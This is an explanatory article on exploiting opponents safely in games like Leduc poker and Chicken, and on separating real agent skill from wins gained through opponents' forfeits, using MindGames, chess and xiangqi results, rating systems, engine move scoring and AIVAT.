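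The budget gives a weaker guarantee than the one based on gifts. It applies to each hand, so a perfect opponent could in principle win up to 120 chips over 800 hands, even if it had given nothing away first. But the agent can start exploiting an opponent without waiting for a gift.

#### Finding the mistakes

The agent still won only about 18% of what it could have won if it had known each opponent's strategy. Small deviations take a long time to confirm. Of the 12 opponents that deviated only slightly, the agent had begun to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for about 1.3 chips per hand, but the situation in which they blundered arose so rarely that the agent won nothing extra from them in 800 hands.

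Hidden cards make this harder. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, points out that a poker player who folds doesn't reveal their cards, so an agent that learns only from revealed hands gets a biased picture of how its opponent plays. If an opponent either folds or calls, and calling always reveals the cards, every revealed hand is a call, so the agent estimates that the opponent never folds.

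In Guo's solution, the agent sometimes plays on until the cards are revealed, using only strategies that keep its worst-case loss within a limit. It can then work out by subtraction how often the opponent folded strong and weak hands. Suppose the opponent faces a bet 1,000 times and has a strong hand about half the time. If it calls with 450 strong hands and 100 weak ones, it must have folded about 50 strong hands and 400 weak ones. In one test of a million hands, against an opponent that folded too often in the last round of betting, this raised the gain the agent could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692. The calculation assumes the opponent doesn't change its play.

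### Larger games, more players and language models

Li and Huang's check needs the complete game tree. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, but calculating the response takes nearly 7 seconds, even though the game has only 288 distinct decision situations. Researchers have calculated exact best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a far larger game with fixed bet sizes. For chess, Go or full-size no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, they have to rely on trained attackers, like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, which may miss weaknesses.

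For large poker games, researchers combine restricted responses with a search that looks only a few moves ahead. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) gives a guarantee for this approach that allows for errors in the estimated values of later positions. But the method assumes perfect play beyond the search limit, so it misses mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues used the opponent model to predict the opponent's later moves too, which more than doubled the agent's winnings against opponents that made such mistakes in poker and Battleship.

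*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats exploiting an opponent as safe if it leaves the agent no more exploitable than before. This standard doesn't require an exact equilibrium. If the original strategy has a serious weakness, as KataGo's did, an agent can meet the standard and still lose badly.

With three or more players, or when the players' rewards don't add up to zero, equilibrium play no longer has its guarantee. Ganzfried and Sun note that such games can have many equilibria, and a player following one of them may do badly if the others follow different ones. An agent can still find the strategy with the best worst case, but this assumes that all the other players want to hurt it, even at their own expense.

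*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise in which each opponent acts in its own interest most of the time but, with some probability ε, tries to minimize the agent's payoff. One example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

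If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving earns −q on average and going straight earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. These are equal when q is 0.1, so in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each swerves 90% of the time. A hostile driver always goes straight, so once ε exceeds 0.1, the agent should always swerve.

Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, for any number of players, but finding one is in general at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium. A safe equilibrium also doesn't limit the agent's losses the way the zero-sum methods do. The agent must choose ε in advance, and it may do badly if opponents are hostile more often than it assumed.

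Researchers could apply the exact check to a language model playing a game as small as Kuhn poker by measuring the model's probabilities in every situation. The result would hold only for the prompts they tested, because different wording could change how the model plays. In open-ended conversation, nobody can list every message a counterpart might send, so there is no complete game tree to search.

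A simpler check on the final decision can still provide some protection. In the bargaining game where language models accepted deals that lost them money, a program that blocked any deal priced below the model's own cost would have guaranteed the model a profit of at least 0, whatever the other side wrote. But a persuasive opponent could still take the entire joint profit.

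## How can one tell a skilled agent from one that met poor opponents?

Developers usually report how often an agent won, which means little unless we know who it played. Suppose agents A and B each win 60 of 100 games, but half of A's games end because the opponent makes an illegal move, while B's opponents never make one.

| Agent | Wins by the opponent's illegal move | Wins in games played to the end | Total |
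|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 100 |
| B | 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 |

Ratings are meant to account for differences between opponents. Elo, the system chess players use, predicts how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. If A and B each win 60% of their games against opponents rated 1500, both get a rating of about 1570. TrueSkill, which also handles team games, estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every game. But both systems use only the result, so a win from an opponent's illegal move counts as much as a win by checkmate.

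Setting those wins aside doesn't prove that B is better. If A's opponents throw away half their games against everyone and still have ratings of 1500, they must win nearly all the games they finish against others at that level, so A's 20% against them could be the better result. Finding out would require both agents to play the same opponents.

*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy-game test for language models, ranks models by points per match but warns that these scores aren't comparable between models that faced different opponents. It also fitted a rating that accounts for the opponents, but the confidence intervals of the top three models overlapped.

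A single rating also fails when an agent's results depend on the type of opponent, as with the Go adversary that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. *SocialGym* (2026) checks for this by refitting each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. The overall rating predicted the actual win rate to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases, so the ratings held up well. The check can't detect a weakness that all the opponents share.

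### The MindGames audit

The organisers of the MindGames competition checked their own results for this problem. *MINDGAMES* covers 944 agents and 29,571 games, first on an open ladder and then in a final stage of 4,264 games. The software recorded invalid actions, such as a badly formatted move or a Codenames clue that gave away a hidden word. Each game handled them differently.

| Game | Effect of an invalid action | Games with an error, open ladder | Games with an error, final stage |
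|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | Two in a row in a vote eliminate the player; the software corrects some others | 77.9% | 50.3% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Colonel Blotto | Two in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, three players | The software plays "cooperate" instead | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for the prisoner's dilemma don't show that the agents made no errors, because the software replaced every invalid action. A replacement can also raise the opponent's score. If the substituted action is to cooperate, an opponent who defects earns 5 points instead of the 1 it would earn if both players defected.

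For each agent, the audit counted games with no errors, games in which the agent erred, games in which another player erred, and games that ended because of an error. In Secret Mafia, six players talk and vote, and most of them try to identify the two secret mafia members. These are the figures for two of the leading agents and for Phoenix, which finished fifth among the small models.

| Agent | Games | No errors by anyone | Agent erred | Another player erred | Another player's error ended the game |
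|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming (1st) | 130 | 1 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten (2nd) | 132 | 1 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Phoenix (5th) | 132 | 1 | 111 | 92 | 53 |

Almost all of the leaders' games contained errors. Games that an error cut short lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, so the players had little time to deceive or detect anyone. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound", meaning that an agent can rank highly by avoiding errors while others fail. They conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly measure how well agents avoid errors, and that the Codenames rankings measure a mix of this and skill.

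The counts don't show how many wins the errors produced, because "another player" can be a teammate. In Codenames, which has two teams of two, the three categories add up to the number of games each leading agent played, so a teammate's illegal clue must count as another player's error.

#### A fourth place built on forfeits

Colonel Blotto has only two players, so every forfeit is a win for the other player. Combining the audit's error counts with its win rates gives the following results for the five small models in the final stage.

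| Agent | Games | Wins | Wins by forfeit | Win rate in games without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 98 | 85 | 1 | 87% |
| STARS | 105 | 65 | 2 | 61% |
| RLGaming | 243 | 117 | 3 | 48% |
| Corleone | 183 | 73 | 71 | 2% |
| Odyssean | 79 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 games |

Excluding forfeits barely changes the top three. Corleone, however, won only 2 of its 112 error-free games, and its 40% win rate came almost entirely from 71 wins by forfeit. Odyssean forfeited 77 games, the same number that the other four agents won by forfeit in total, so all 71 of Corleone's forfeit wins were almost certainly against Odyssean.

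The organisers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the games that end early typically last less than half the expected length. Colonel Blotto's error rate of 8.5% doesn't trigger this warning, yet Corleone's record is nearly worthless as evidence of skill. Because the rule is applied to all of a game's matches together, it can miss an agent that happened to meet one unreliable opponent many times, so each agent's matches need their own error count.

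#### The reference pool

On the open ladder, agents could also raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak programs that the organisers had left online. For the final stage, the organisers fixed those programs' ratings and mostly matched competitors with one another. They have since released MG-Ref, a frozen pool of opponents for testing new agents.

The agents in the pool were chosen for high ratings and low error rates. There are three for Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them, spread evenly over seats and opponents. Only the new agent's rating changes. The report has to include the error counts.

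This makes results comparable and removes most, though not all, of the wins that come from opponents' mistakes. In Codenames, the three reference agents gave illegal clues in 6% to 25% of their games. The organisers point out that the three caused no fatal errors in 1,061 games of the other two types, but 615 of those were prisoner's dilemma games, where a fatal error was impossible.

The 30 games of Colonel Blotto give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a very weak agent but not to rank similar ones. Anyone can download the pool and train an agent specifically to beat it, so a frozen pool works best for testing agents that have never played against it.

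### Forfeits in chess and xiangqi

Chess tests show how much forfeits can distort a ranking. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had language models play one another and included a player that chose legal moves at random. The random player won 91 of its 284 games, 87 of them by forfeit, and finished above 13 of the language-model entries. It scored 54%, with a draw counted as half a win. Without the forfeits, it would have had 4 wins, 67 losses and 126 draws, a score of 34%.

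Most entries in that test received a list of legal moves, but one version of DeepSeek-V3 played without it. It had a rating of 1482, even though all 48 of its games ended in a forfeit, 34 won and 14 lost.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first tested models against a random player that never made illegal moves, so a model could win only by checkmate, not by forfeit. Models trained to reason at length won 45.4% of these games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Failures to follow the instructions ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the others'. A win could still easily come from a blunder, since a random player makes many. The strongest models then played a chess engine.

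Newer models still forfeit, depending on the setting. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested 12 models on 119 endgames from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which the model's side could force checkmate. The model saw the board after every move in one setting and only at the start in the other. Each model made 357 attempts per setting.

| Model | Wins, board shown | Lost through invalid actions, board shown | Lost through invalid actions, board hidden |
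|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 23.5% |

A low forfeit rate is poor evidence of skill. When it could see the board, Qwen 3.7 Max forfeited a quarter of its attempts through invalid actions or missing commands, but still won more than most models. Excluding those forfeits, its win rate would be 8.3%, close to GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek V3.2 never forfeited in that setting and hardly ever won.

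The forfeit rate also depends on the test. When the board was hidden, the instructions described the standard opening position, but play began from an endgame. About 70% of the rejected first-turn moves would have been legal only from the standard opening, so some models were probably following the misleading instructions rather than losing track of the board.

Even this test did not fully remove the opponent's mistakes. The defender was Pikafish, a strong xiangqi program, but it couldn't load two of the 119 positions, so a simpler program defended those. They accounted for 39 of the 178 wins in the setting where the board was shown. Across both settings, 18 wins came from one position in which the substitute lost by checking endlessly, which the rules forbid.

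### Better measures and what they need

No single measure separates skill from the opponent's failures in every game.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results without forfeits | A record of who made each error | Ordinary blunders, and errors the agent provoked |
| Play against unseen, error-free opponents | Competent opponents from outside training | Weaknesses those opponents don't exploit |
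| Exploitability | A complete game tree or a newly trained attacker | Attacks the attacker doesn't find |
| Move quality | A strong engine, and usually a game with open information | Good choices against a particular weak opponent |
| Luck-adjusted score | Known odds, value estimates and at least one player's strategy | The opponent's weakness |

The easiest check is to exclude forfeits, but the agent's own forfeits should be treated differently from its opponents'. An agent that can't reliably produce a legal move has a real weakness, so its own forfeits should be reported separately. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports them this way for a small model playing a simple board game. Before training, the model forfeited 121 of 160 games. Afterwards it forfeited none of 154, and all 84 of its losses came from ordinary play.

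Excluding games can also bias the result, because a skilled agent may have provoked some of the forfeits by creating difficult positions.

Opponents that never make illegal moves may still be very weak. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), two small language models could choose only legal moves in a new strategy game, yet they won 10% and 2% of their games against a random player. A good test needs opponents that are competent as well as reliable. Chess engines with adjustable strength are convenient, because an opponent that is much too strong would win every game, and the results would show little about the agent's skill. Kolasani and colleagues used games against such engines to estimate an Elo rating of about 758 for o3, one of the strongest models they tested.

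Researchers rarely use the same opponents. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. No two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games.

#### Scoring the moves

An engine can judge an agent's moves regardless of who won, so an opponent's later mistake doesn't make a bad move look good. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, a move counted as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. By this measure, GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, on 4.2%.

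An agent's opponents influence which positions it meets. Liu and colleagues counted how often a player's move was among the engine's top three choices. Their random player chose such a move 40.3% of the time in its own games, but only 14.8% of the time in a fixed set of test positions. Many of its games were long, and late positions often offer few moves or several equally good ones. Agents should therefore be compared on the same positions.

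An engine also scores each move as if the opponent will reply well, so it marks a trap as an error even when the agent has good reason to expect the opponent to fall for it. This makes move quality a better measure of general skill than of how well an agent adapts to weak players.

### Removing luck from poker results

In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a seven-day, 80,000-hand match between a program called Claudico and four professionals. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet), which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

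Their method, AIVAT, adjusts the result for each lucky or unlucky event. It needs an estimate of what each situation is worth. Whenever a card appears, it adds this correction to the result:

correction = average value before the card − value after the card

Suppose one card in four makes the agent's hand worth 8 chips and the others leave it worth nothing. Before the card is dealt, the hand is worth 2 chips on average, so a good card has a correction of 2 − 8 = −6 and a bad one has a correction of 2 − 0 = +2. If the agent gets the good card and wins 10 chips, the hand counts as a win of 10 − 6 = 4. The corrections average zero, since 1/4 × (−6) + 3/4 × 2 = 0.

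AIVAT treats the agent's own random choices the same way. If the agent's strategy is to bluff a third of the time, whether it bluffed in a particular hand is partly luck. AIVAT also averages over the other cards the agent could have held, given how it bet. This works because the opponent couldn't see the agent's cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones it held. Researchers therefore need to know the agent's strategy but not the opponent's.

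Burch and colleagues prove that the adjusted score is right on average even if the value estimates are poor, although better estimates remove more noise. In no-limit poker, their method, AIVAT, can reduce the hands needed by more than a factor of 10. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 68% over a million hands of self-play, which would reduce the hands needed to about a tenth. Needing fewer hands matters most in matches against people. The match that tested the poker program Libratus took four professionals 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

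AIVAT estimates what the agent earns on average against the opponent it actually played, so it doesn't correct for a poor opponent. For "always rock" against the scissors-heavy program, that average is +0.4 per round. AIVAT would give that figure after fewer rounds, but it wouldn't show that "always rock" would lose every round to an opponent that always plays paper.

### Checking a trained agent

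These measures can be combined into a short check:

1. Log who erred. Record every invalid action and large blunder, who made it and what the agent had just done, including errors that the software corrects automatically. Save the positions so that a simulator can return to them.
2. Classify the wins. Count those that came from a forfeit, those that followed an opponent's large blunder, and the rest. For a sample of the errors, return to the position before the agent's last move, try other moves and see how often the opponent still errs. If the rate stays the same, that move did not provoke the mistake.
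3. Retest with the errors removed. Let the opponents choose only from legal moves, or change the one rule that causes their mistake and leave the rest alone. Then test the agent against competent opponents it has never met.

In the last step, a large fall in the win rate suggests that the agent depended on its opponents' errors. For example, the Pommerman team's win rate fell from about 70% to 10% when its opponents stopped laying careless bombs. The retest needs enough games to measure such a fall. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 385 games, though AIVAT can reduce that number in poker.

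If the agent will face opponents after deployment that make the same errors, the original win rate is still the better predictor of how often it will win. Developers then need to repeat the check whenever those opponents change.
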